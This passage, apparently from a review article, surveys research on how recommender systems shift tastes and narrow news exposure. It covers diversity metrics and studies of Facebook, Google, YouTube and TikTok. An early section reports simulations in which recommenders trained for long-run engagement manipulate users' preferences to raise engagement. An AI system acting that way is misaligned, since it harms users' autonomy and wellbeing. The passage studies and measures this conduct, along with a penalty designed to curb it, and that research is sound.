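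They also use two standards to decide which changes to worry about: the preferences the user started with, and those the user would develop with a random feed, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system earns credit for choices that score well by both standards and by the user's preferences at the time. The table gives total scores from their simulation, in which the users' true preferences were known.

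| Recommender trained for | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalised system predictably does better on the two standards it was trained to meet, so its loss of engagement is the more useful result. Engagement is 30% lower than under unrestricted long-run training, but only 8% lower than under training for the next choice.

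The forecasts were less accurate than the table's scores. For the unrestricted long-run system, the learned network estimated a score of 1.28, judged by users' starting preferences, when the true score was −0.08. Its estimates still put the systems in the right order. The researchers built the incentive to shift users into their simulation. The results therefore show what such a system would do where that incentive exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms. The researchers wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

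### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Apart from the bedtime campaign, the results above all come from mathematics or simulation. Language models have made simulated users more lifelike, but simulated users are still not evidence of how real people behave. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users who saw only action and horror films came to rate those genres higher, mostly after 20 pages of recommendations. This reproduces a known psychological effect of repeated exposure, which the language model could have learned from its training text. The paper calls for further validation.

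*From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) compared simulated choices with the real film ratings of 2,461 people. The simulations covered two years and used five recommenders and 14 common rules for how users choose from a list. No rule was the best fit for more than about a quarter of users. Even with the best combination, a person's simulated and real choices had a film in common in only about 4% of months.

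The simulated and real mixes of genres looked much more alike, scoring up to 0.87 out of 1. But both profiles included the same ratings from the year before the simulation began, and even random recommendations scored between 0.83 and 0.86, so a high score is weak evidence that a simulation gets changes in taste right. The rule that came closest on individual films came last on genres more often than any other, so a simulation tuned for one purpose may be poor for another.

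*From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses taste more directly. It follows the listening of 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 in 2011, and compares the new artists they took up over the following years with the choices of simulated listeners. The real listeners drifted away from their early genres, and the younger ones drifted further. The 13-year-olds began to drift almost at once. The simulated listeners drifted too, but overall the distance did not depend on age. With one recommender they stayed closer to their early tastes than real people did, and with another they moved further away.

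A simulation can therefore get a general trend roughly right while being wrong about who changes and how much. The Delft studies mostly tested rules for choosing from a list, not the formulas for taste change used by Jiang and colleagues or by Dean and Morgenstern, which have been checked even less. The real records also reflect the influence of recommendations, because the film ratings come from MovieLens, which, as Chaney and colleagues note, is a recommendation site.

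### Field evidence on taste

Field evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. *Algorithmically Created Cultural Tastes*, a 2025 conference abstract about music, reports that listeners with broad tastes narrowed over time while those with narrow tastes broadened somewhat. Recommendations might cause this, but so might chance, since anyone whose listening happened to be unusually varied in the first few months will tend to look narrower later, even if their tastes haven't changed.

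When Indian users in Kalra's study lost their personalised feeds, they spent 35% less time on the app. This is some evidence that feeds don't change tastes quickly. If people quickly learned to like whatever a feed supplied, the drop over that first month should have been smaller. But a month may be too short for tastes to adapt, and people who left the app had no chance to get used to the new feed.

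An older experiment, *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), measured music preferences more directly. Participants chose an unfamiliar genre and explored it with a playlist tool for six weeks. Among the 251 who finished, the tracks they played most on Spotify moved slightly closer to the chosen genre, by 0.034 on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. The study had no group without the tool, so some participants might have explored the genre anyway.

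But the researchers did randomise the first playlist. Some people got songs typical of the genre, and others got songs from the genre that resembled what they already liked. The playlist of typical songs led to a larger shift, which is reasonable evidence that one early recommendation can affect listening weeks later. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the tool saved its playlists to people's Spotify accounts, and playing them could directly change people's most-played tracks.

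### Whose preferences should judge?

Even perfect measurements would not settle whether to judge a recommender by the preferences users start with or the ones they have later. In Carroll and colleagues' table, the long-run system was the best of the three when judged by users' preferences at the time, but what those users chose had no value by the preferences they started with.

One answer is to rely on people's later preferences, since they now have to live with the feed. Ordinary engagement measures already do this. But Carroll and colleagues observe that a system could then completely overwrite someone's preferences and still appear to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged. Dean and Morgenstern's result adds to the problem. If people come to love almost anything they mildly liked at first, their later approval is hardly evidence that the system chose well.

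Judging recommendations by a person's earlier preferences rules this out, but it treats all growth as damage. In an essay, Samsun Knight imagines a recommender in charge of music discovery in 1978. It plays early hip-hop to disco and funk fans, gets little engagement because people need to hear an unfamiliar sound several times before they like it, and stops recommending it. That system would have matched its listeners' existing tastes, but many of them would have missed music they could have loved. Sticking to last year's preferences makes even less sense for a 13-year-old.

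Another option is to ask what the person would have come to like without the recommender. This standard allows for growth in taste and holds the system responsible only for the changes it causes. Carroll and colleagues' ideal comparison is a user who could see all the content and fully control how their preferences develop. No such user exists, so the researchers use a random feed instead. This is a poor substitute, since even random recommendations slowly push interests to extremes in Jiang and colleagues' model.

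The Conversation's *Spotify daylist algorithms don't just react to your music taste* raises a deeper objection, that outside influences shape taste before a recommender can learn from it or change it. Radio stations and friends influenced what people liked long before recommenders existed. Knight notes that black radio was reluctant to play hip-hop for years, even after it was clear that the music could sell. Decisions like that one would partly shape people's tastes even without an algorithm, and there is no general reason to prefer those tastes over ones an algorithm has influenced.

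It may be better to judge a change in taste by how it came about. Liang and Willemsen's participants chose a genre, knew the tool would lead them towards it, and had a slider for how far to go. They agreed to the change beforehand, so it seems harmless even if their tastes moved a long way. The same change would be more troubling if a system had caused it because, say, jazz fans are easier to predict. This standard fits the idea of reflective preference, but it is hard to apply. People cannot fully know what a new taste will be like before they have it, and a feed that changes what they like may also change what they approve of on reflection.

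Carroll and colleagues compromise by adding the three scores with equal weight. Choosing the weights is a moral judgement that data can't settle, but the separate scores can still serve as a warning. If they are roughly similar, it matters little whose preferences count, but if they differ as much as they did under the long-run system, the platform should ask people whether they want their tastes to change in the way the feed is changing them.

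## How is diversity of exposure measured?

A feed can narrow what its users see without changing their tastes. Researchers have looked for this for more than a decade, and their results conflict. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles on social media in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. They counted 76 that supported the idea, 27 with mixed results and 26 with little or no support. Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences between platforms and countries, but much of it arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

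### Available, shown, clicked and believed

Suppose a news site publishes 100 articles in a day. Its app shows a reader 20 of them, she opens five, and one changes her mind. Researchers can measure diversity at any of these steps, and the results can differ a lot.

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for one day on MSN News in autumn 2019. Sport made up 30% of the articles in that day's data, 16% of the articles the site showed people and 25% of the articles they clicked. Readers seem to have neglected sport if we compare their clicks with all the articles in the data, but to have sought it out if we compare them with the articles they were shown. These figures don't measure what readers believed afterwards, which would take a survey.

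Researchers also have to decide whether to measure diversity of sources, viewpoints or topics. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report offer many sources but only one viewpoint, while a single newspaper can publish columnists on both sides of a tax dispute. A feed can cover gardening, football and tax even if every post about tax comes from the same side.

### The common formulas

Intra-list distance is the average dissimilarity between the items in a list:

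$$\text{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. If a list contains two reports of the same match that are 0.2 apart, and an article on the budget that is 0.9 from each report, it scores (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.67.

Measured diversity depends heavily on how researchers define the distance between articles. Vrijenhoek and colleagues used word overlap. Four trained recommenders all scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on the MSN data, because two news articles seldom share many words. These scores measure almost nothing about viewpoints, since two columns that attack the same tax in different words would count as far apart.

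Shannon entropy measures how evenly a feed is spread over categories such as sources:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feed that comes from source $i$. A feed with 80% from one source and 20% from another has an entropy of 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A 50/50 feed has 1 bit, the maximum for two sources, and a feed with only one source has 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to picture: the 80/20 feed is as varied as one split evenly among 1.65 sources. But entropy ignores how much the sources differ, so two conservative newspapers in equal shares score the same as a conservative one and a socialist one.

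The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how far attention is concentrated on a few items:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the number of views of item $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average. It is 0 when every item gets equal attention and approaches 1 when one item out of very many gets it all. If four outlets get 70, 10, 10 and 10 views, the coefficient is 0.45. If the researcher also counts four small outlets that nobody looked at, it rises to 0.73, although no one's behaviour has changed. The entropy is 1.36 bits in both cases.

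Political studies often report the share of like-minded or cross-cutting items, but that share depends on which items are included in the total. Suppose a feed of 100 posts has 20 about politics, of which ten agree with the user, four disagree and six take no side. Like-minded posts then make up 10% of the feed, 50% of its political posts, or 71% of the political posts that take a side.

### One person or the whole audience

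A varied audience can consist of people with narrow feeds. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only users of a service that carries two sources, A and B.

| What they see | Average entropy of their own feeds | Entropy of both feeds together |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sees only A, Ben sees only B | 0 | 1 |
| Both see A and B equally | 1 | 1 |
| Both see only A | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, neither Anna nor Ben has any individual diversity, but aggregate diversity is as high as it can be. In the second case, there is diversity of both kinds. If the service moved them from the second case to the first by personalising their feeds, it would put each of them in a filter bubble, but a measure of aggregate diversity would not change.

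The gap between the two columns shows how much the two feeds differ from each other. It is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are Anna's and Ben's mixes of sources. It is 1 in the first case and 0 in the others. Aggregate diversity is therefore the average diversity within people's feeds plus the difference between them, which is why studies of individual feeds and studies of a whole market's sales or listening can reach opposite conclusions about the same service.

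### Which side is an article on?

To measure exposure to political views, researchers need to know which side each item is on, and they can't read millions of posts. The quickest method gives every article the political score of its outlet. A football report in a conservative newspaper then counts as conservative, and so does a guest column by a liberal. Someone who visits that paper only for the football would appear to be in a conservative bubble.

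Another method labels an article by the politics of the people who share it. This can distinguish between articles from the same outlet, but people also share things to mock them, and a conservative paper's report on a Republican scandal may spread mostly among Democrats. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a related practice, inferring people's politics from their online connections, can be circular. If a study labels users conservative because they retweet conservative accounts, and then finds that conservatives retweet conservative accounts, part of that finding follows from how it labeled them.

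Human readers can pick up tone and sarcasm, but they are slow, and their own politics can bias their judgments. Partisans tend to see neutral coverage as slanted against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Milli and colleagues asked participants to judge the tweets in their own feeds, and guarded against this bias by having GPT-4 label the same tweets.

Language models can label every post separately and cheaply, but their mistakes are harder to average out, because a model that mislabels a certain kind of joke as serious will do so throughout the data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that content-based methods need labelled examples, which are scarce for new events such as the war in Ukraine. Newer models need fewer examples, but researchers still have to check the labels against human judgements, and people disagree, as they did about the values in the posts that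 Epstein and colleagues collected.

Some news researchers use media frames instead of labelling sides, as in *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) and *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025). A frame is the angle from which an article presents an issue, such as its cost or its morality. Frames are a loose substitute for viewpoints, since two articles can both discuss the cost of immigration and reach opposite conclusions.

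### How definitions drive the findings

Of the studies that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 85 analysed records of online behaviour. Most of these mapped who retweets, follows or likes whom, and looked for clusters of like-minded people. They usually found echo chambers. Another 20 were surveys, most of which asked about all the media people use, including television and newspapers. The surveys more often had mixed or negative results. An earlier review of 55 studies by Terren and Borge had found the same split between behavioural records and self-reports.

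The same person's exposure can look narrow or diverse depending on what is measured. Suppose a man sees 100 political posts, 60 from his own side and 40 from the other, and retweets five, all from his own side. A map of retweets would place him entirely with his own side, even though 40 of the posts he saw came from the other. If he also watches the evening news on television, a survey of all the media he uses would show still more variety.

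Errors in the methods could add to the split between the two groups of studies. Behavioural records contain too many very active partisans, while people answering surveys may exaggerate how often they hear from the other side. Either group of studies could therefore be partly wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues count 76 of 129 studies as supporting the echo chamber hypothesis, but this doesn't mean that feeds probably create bubbles. They use "echo chamber" for filter bubbles too, so their count doesn't separate the effect of a recommender from the effect of people choosing whom to associate with. To keep the number of results manageable, they left "content exposure" and "recommendation algorithms" out of their search terms, which may have excluded studies of what feeds show. The review covers research up to the end of 2023, and 54 of the studies concern the United States. Studies from the US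 and Britain supported the hypothesis more often than those from Germany, France and the Netherlands, perhaps because countries that are already divided produce divided networks. But only a handful of studies covered each of those last three countries.

### What is news recommendation for?

Even with perfect labels, researchers would have to decide what mix of news a feed should contain. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) argues that the right mix depends on what role one thinks the media should play in a democracy, and describes several such roles.

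On the liberal model, people know best what they need. A recommender should help them find it, respect their privacy and let them change its settings. If they choose cat videos and celebrity news, that is fine, provided they learn enough to vote when an election comes. A narrow feed can even be an "expertise bubble" that helps someone learn a subject in depth.

Citizens have more responsibility under the participatory model. They have a duty to take part in public life, so a recommender should give them a fair picture of the main views in society, and might nudge a reader of celebrity news towards some political news. On the deliberative model, democracy depends on people weighing up views that conflict with their own. The recommender should give opposing views equal space, whatever their popularity, and favour a calm tone. This model needs personalisation too, because the recommender needs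 data on what readers have already seen in order to challenge them. Helberger also sketches a critical model, in which the recommender favours marginalised voices and allows anger and provocation.

*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that this field relies too much on liberal and deliberative theory and neglects agonism. Agonists hold that political conflict is permanent and that democracy should give it an outlet instead of trying to resolve it.

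### From theories to scores

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turned the four models into five measures. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) put these on a common scale. Each RADio measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix in a user's recommendations and some other mix. A score of 0 means the two mixes are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The table shows what each model calls for.

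| Measure | Recommendations compared with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by topic | the user's reading history | low | high | – | – |
| Calibration, by complexity | the user's reading history | low | low | – | – |
| Fragmentation, by news event | other users' recommendations | high | low | low | – |
| Activation (emotional strength) | available articles | – | medium | low | high |
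| Representation of viewpoints | available articles | – | in proportion | equal | inverse |
| Alternative voices (minorities) | available articles | – | medium | – | high |

Suppose 80% of the available articles about a planned road support it and 20% oppose it. The participatory target is the same 80/20 mix, the deliberative target is 50/50, and the critical target is 20/80. An 80/20 feed matches the participatory target and is at distance 0.27 from the deliberative target and 0.53 from the critical target. A 50/50 feed matches the deliberative target and is at distance 0.27 from each of the others. Entropy is highest for the 50/50 feed, so a researcher who treats higher entropy as better has adopted the deliberative target, perhaps without noticing. Few editors would choose that target for articles about whether a well-tested vaccine works.

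Smaller decisions also change the scores. RADio divides each item's weight by its position, because people look less at items further down. If the first article in a list supports the road and the next two oppose it, the opposing articles make up 67% of the list but get 45% of the weight. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues replaced broad topics such as sport with narrower ones such as baseball, the average calibration score on the MSN data rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 for the same recommendations.

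According to the 2020 paper, not every list has to cover all opinions, as long as the recommendations are balanced in total. But the paper averages scores calculated separately for each user, which doesn't measure that total balance. If Anna sees only supporters of the road and Ben only opponents, the total is perfectly balanced, yet each feed is 0.56 away from the equal target, so the average is also 0.56.

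The labels used to calculate diversity scores can be very crude. The 2020 paper describes sorting opinions by side as extremely complex even for humans, and suggests counting mentions of politicians and parties instead, although an article may mention a party only to attack it. To find minority voices in the MSN data, Vrijenhoek and colleagues counted named people whom they could not match to a Wikipedia page. This method counts little-known members of the majority group as minority voices and leaves out well-known minority politicians. The researchers acknowledge that it is a great oversimplification.

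*D-RDW* (2025) compares recommenders on Danish news. The leading algorithms changed from one measure to the next, and even the best possible Gini score depended on the target the researchers chose. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) observe in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that evaluations of news recommenders typically measure how well they predict clicks, and that relatively few papers try to measure diversity.

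A high RADio score is also easily mistaken for high diversity. On the MSN data, a random selection of articles scored highest on every measure, including the two on viewpoints and minority voices, which should be high under the critical model. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject the conclusion that random selection would serve that model, and the road example supports them. A feed that leaves out the opponents is 0.33 away from the available articles, while one that raises their share from 20% to 50% is 0.27 away. The feed without the minority gets the higher score, unless the researcher compares both feeds with the reversed proportions instead.

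## Do recommendations narrow the news and viewpoints people see?

Studies that record what appears on people's screens mostly find that recommender systems slightly narrow the political news people see, but less than people's own networks and choices do. Nearly all of these studies concern Americans, and the largest use data collected between 2013 and 2023. For most of that time, feeds consisted mainly of posts from friends and followed accounts. On TikTok, the recommender system chooses almost everything, and one day of partisan viewing tilted new accounts' feeds for the rest of the week.

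### Facebook in 2014

One way to estimate how much the algorithm narrows the news people see is to follow news through several stages and measure how much variety is lost at each. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) did this with 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. The study, which Facebook funded, ran from July 2014 to January 2015 and covered about 226,000 links to hard news, such as politics and world affairs. The researchers classified each link as liberal or conservative according to who shared it, then measured how much of the news at each stage was cross-cutting, meaning from the side opposed to the user's. These rounded figures come from their summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015).

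| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Appeared in the user's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

Ranking reduced the share of news people saw from the other side by about one percentage point for both liberals and conservatives. Their choice of friends made far more difference, especially for liberals, who had fewer friends sharing such news.

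In relative terms, the ranking made cross-cutting stories 8% less likely than like-minded ones to reach liberals' screens, and 5% less likely to reach conservatives'. Once a story was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely. Clicking therefore had a larger effect than the ranking for conservatives, but a slightly smaller one for liberals. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure more than algorithms do, which holds for liberals only if choosing one's friends counts as a choice about news.

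Users don't choose their Facebook friends entirely on their own, because Facebook also recommends friends. Messing, one of the three researchers, acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that their conclusion had ignored this. The ranking also learned from earlier clicks, so part of the effect attributed to the algorithm reflected users' own tastes. Finally, the study covered only the 9% of American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and their networks may not have been typical.

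### Browsing and search

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, compared the routes by which people reach news, using browsing records from March to May 2013 for 50,383 Americans who regularly read news online. They scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, and measured segregation as the typical difference between the scores of the outlets that two random readers visit. Overall segregation was 0.11, roughly the difference between ABC News and Fox News. The table shows segregation for each route.

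| How the reader reached the article | Reporting | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Directly, through the outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media or web-based email | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Readers who came to news through social media or search were further apart politically in what they read, mainly in opinion pieces, than readers who went straight to a news site. Yet they also read more from the side they disliked.

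Social media can move readers further apart on average and still show them more of the other side, because people who go directly to news sites tend to stick to one or two outlets. In the sample, 78% got most of their news from a single outlet. Suppose Anna reads only CNN, which scores 0.42, and Ben reads only NBC News, which scores 0.50. They are 0.08 apart, and neither reads a partisan outlet from the other side. On social media, nine in ten of Anna's articles come from the Huffington Post (0.35) and one in ten from Fox News (0.59), while Ben reads the same two outlets in the reverse proportions. Their averages are now 0.19 apart, but one in ten of the articles each of them reads comes from the other side.

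These figures don't isolate the effect of ranking. Flaxman and colleagues say the extra distance on social media could come from the algorithm, people's contacts, what people click, or all three. That distance had little effect on people's reading as a whole, because they got 79% of the reporting and 67% of the opinion they read by going directly to news sites. At the time, only about one in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to substantive news.

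To separate what a search engine shows from what people pick, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved their Google results. A few hundred people took part around each of the 2018 and 2020 US elections, and the study appeared in *Nature* in 2023. The researchers scored news sites from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to 1, for a site that only Republicans shared. They then measured the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

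| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in search results was slightly larger than the distance between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* on this scale (0.026). The gap in all the news people visited was about as large as the distance between Fox News and Breitbart.

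Robertson and colleagues found that differences in people's searches and backgrounds largely explained the small gap in results. For example, someone who searches for "illegal aliens" and someone who searches for "undocumented workers" may well get different pages even without personalisation. The finding is good evidence against a strong political filter bubble on Google in those years. But each site had a single score, so the study would miss a difference between two people who saw different articles from the same newspaper.

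### Political news on Facebook in 2020

That weakness is central to a dispute about a much larger study. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) repeated the stage-by-stage comparison with aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared all the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear and what people engaged with. They report that ideological segregation was high and rose at each stage.

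They also found that a substantial part of the news was consumed almost only by conservatives, with no equivalent for liberals. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners had rated as misinformation were in that conservative part. This shows that many conservatives shared a separate news diet, but it doesn't show that the ranking caused this, because only the difference between the news available to people and the news displayed to them is evidence of the ranking's effect.

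The segregation index runs from 0, when liberals and conservatives use exactly the same sources, to 1, when they have none in common. In its standard form it is

$$S = \sum_j \left(\frac{C_j}{C} - \frac{L_j}{L}\right)\frac{C_j}{C_j+L_j}$$

where $C_j$ and $L_j$ are the numbers of conservative and liberal views of source $j$, and $C$ and $L$ are the totals. The result depends heavily on what counts as a source. Suppose 100 conservatives watch one YouTube clip and 100 liberals watch another. If each clip is a source, $S$ is 1. If all of YouTube is one source, $S$ is 0.

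In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing pointed out that segregation rose after ranking only when the researchers counted whole websites. When they counted individual pages, it was about the same before and after. He argues that the page-level figures are right, and the researchers wrote in the original paper that website-level figures understate segregation, perhaps substantially. Messing adds that in a Meta experiment from the same election, the ranked feed showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did.

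González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure hides opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in links posted by friends and pages but greatly reduced it in links posted in groups. They also said that the one-sided cluster on the right grew after ranking, whichever way they counted.

Messing seems to be right about the average, since the page-level comparison is the better one and shows no meaningful change. But the reply shows that the effect varies between people, and someone who belongs to no groups gets only the narrowing effect. The finding on friends' posts also fits the 2015 result, which left out pages and groups.

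The effect of Facebook's ranking on conservatives may have reversed between 2014 and 2020. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing interprets the 2020 data as showing that ranking gave both liberals and conservatives a larger share of liberal content than was in the posts available to them. By this reading, ranking increased the amount of cross-cutting news conservatives saw, whereas in 2014 it had slightly reduced it. He suspects that conservative posts more often broke Facebook's rules or came close enough for the platform to demote them.

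Even a perfect comparison of the news available to users with the news they see would miss part of what Facebook's algorithms do. The available news depends on a user's friends, pages and groups, and Facebook recommends all three. Outside researchers also depended on the company for the numbers, because Meta employees ran the analyses on the raw data, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. It says an independent academic, Michael Wagner, assessed how free those researchers were. Facebook has since added posts from accounts that users don't follow, so the 2020 results do not describe its current feed.

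### YouTube and the counterfactual bots

Critics of YouTube feared that its suggestions led people step by step towards extreme videos. In several audits, YouTube suggested politically slanted videos to bots or people who followed fixed viewing rules, such as always clicking the top suggestion. But studies of real viewing records found that, on average, people did not watch more radical videos over time, and that the radical videos they did watch closely matched what they viewed elsewhere on the web.

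Neither method shows what a person would have watched without the recommender. Suppose YouTube offers a far-right viewer a run of fairly right-wing videos. The suggestions are slanted, but the viewer might have chosen something more extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to make that comparison:

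1. They took a run of 120 videos from a real person's viewing history. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans, recorded from October 2021 to December 2022.
2. Four bots with cleared accounts each watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three let YouTube choose. One always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.
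4. The researchers scored every video by the politics of its channel and subtracted each automatic path's score from that of the person's own path.

If the person's own path averages 0.15, where positive numbers are right-wing, and the top-suggestion path averages 0.05, the difference is 0.10. This person would have seen more moderate videos by following YouTube's top suggestions than by choosing for themselves.

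The experiment ran in early 2023 and used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them chosen because they watched far-right channels. The four paths hardly differed for centrists. For far-right viewers, all three automatic paths were more moderate than the fourth, and the gap grew with the person's partisanship. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap for the top suggestion by about 0.003, so 30 of them would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the scores.

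Hosseinmardi and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their test with people who watched mainly far-left channels. This counts against another explanation for their far-right results, that YouTube's recommendations lean left and so would look moderate compared with what any far-right viewer watches. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, suggests that explanation.

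A more serious problem is that the person's own path includes videos they watched because YouTube had suggested them. If YouTube had spent a year drawing someone to the far right, this method would count the outcome as the person's own taste. A path can also score as moderate without including any opposing views, because the average falls towards zero if the suggestions drift from politics to cookery.

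The same researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when someone's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. On the homepage, a few still appeared after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. So a person who wants to stop getting far-right suggestions can do so fairly easily, but only by watching other things.

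The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel covered only desktop computers. The results also apply only to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its recommendations to reduce what it called borderline content, so they can't show whether the earlier fears were justified at the time. Most older audits can't show this either. According to a *Systematic review* of research on YouTube and problematic content, they mostly ignored personalisation, and only two of the studies used a browser plug-in to follow real users' recommendations.

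### TikTok and other short-video feeds

TikTok users mostly don't choose whose videos they see, so their choice of whom to follow accounts for little of any narrowing. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 one-week trials with new accounts between April and November 2024. On the first day, an account watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels. It then watched whatever the "For You" feed recommended for six days. A third set of accounts skipped the first day's political videos. Three language models labelled the recommended videos with transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

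Republican and Democratic accounts both got more videos from their own side than the untrained accounts did, and this tilt grew as the election approached. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the other side than Republican accounts did.

Most of that extra variety was attacks. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%. These appear to be shares of all partisan videos. If so, about 83% of the partisan videos in Democratic accounts' feeds took their own side, compared with about 92% in Republican accounts' feeds. Both feeds were narrow, though the anti-Democratic videos would raise the Democratic feed's score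 on a standard measure of diversity.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, comments, views and follower counts could not explain the asymmetry. There are still several possible explanations besides a political bias in the code. Eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. TikTok may have treated an account that watched senators' clips as a different kind of viewer from one that watched a popular commentator. Republican creators may also have made more of the kind of video that TikTok recommends.

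The size of the tilt is also hard to apply to real users, because few people watch 400 partisan videos on the day they join or watch every video recommended afterwards. TikTok learns from viewing, so a bot that watches each recommendation keeps changing the feed it is meant to measure. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) avoided this when checking what TikTok had learned from its 25 accounts. Its bots requested the feed, read the first ten video IDs and closed the session before anything played.

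TikTok audits also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier bot studies after three years and got significantly different results. Repeating them took about nine months of one person's work. Watching a video now had the strongest influence on the feed, and the effect grew if the bot watched it for longer or repeatedly. In some cases, TikTok's own data suggested that the platform had ignored deliberate signals. Users who linger over a video they hate may therefore have difficulty showing TikTok that they dislike it.

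The ranking on X (formerly Twitter) may show people a wider range of political views than they say they want. Milli and colleagues built feeds from users' ratings, and these had fewer posts from the other political side than Twitter's feeds did.

### News sites and aggregators

On a personalised news site, friends don't shape what users see, so researchers can change the recommender alone and measure the effect. Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same*, did this with 166 people on a test site that carried articles from 15 established outlets, including the BBC and the *Wall Street Journal*. Participants first saved at least five articles. Two days later, half of them got a feed in which 70% of the articles resembled the ones they had saved, and the other half got a feed in which 30% did.

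People with the more personalised feed said they were already familiar with 71% of what they saw, compared with 36% for people with the less personalised feed. But the two groups rated the diversity of their feeds almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5. The group with the more personalised feed did not report more satisfaction with the articles they chose. Clicks fell between the two sessions, particularly in the group with the less personalised feed.

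This could mean that personalisation doesn't narrow a news feed much, or that people don't notice when it does. The study can't show which, because it measured perceived diversity and not the viewpoints or topics in the feeds. The difference between the feeds may also have been smaller than it sounds. An article counted as familiar if it scored at least 0.5, and its score was 0.6 times its similarity to the saved articles plus 0.4 times a bonus for freshness. An article with the full bonus therefore needed a similarity of only 0.17 out of 1. The articles also came from 15 mainstream outlets, so neither feed could have become very extreme.

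Older evidence comes from a real aggregator, Google News. In Flaxman and colleagues' 2013 data, its readers differed less from one another in the reporting they read than people who reached news any other way, even though Google News personalised its results. An aggregator that draws on many outlets can easily offer more variety than a reader's one favourite newspaper. However, Google News supplied only 0.4% of the news in the data, and its readers may already have wanted variety.

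### People with very narrow diets

A small average effect could mean that everyone loses a little or that a few people lose a lot. In the 2014 Facebook data, ranking reduced the cross-cutting share of news from 29.5% to 28.5% for liberals and conservatives together. The average would fall by that amount if everyone lost one percentage point, which nobody would notice, or if three or four people in every 100 lost all their cross-cutting news and the rest lost none.

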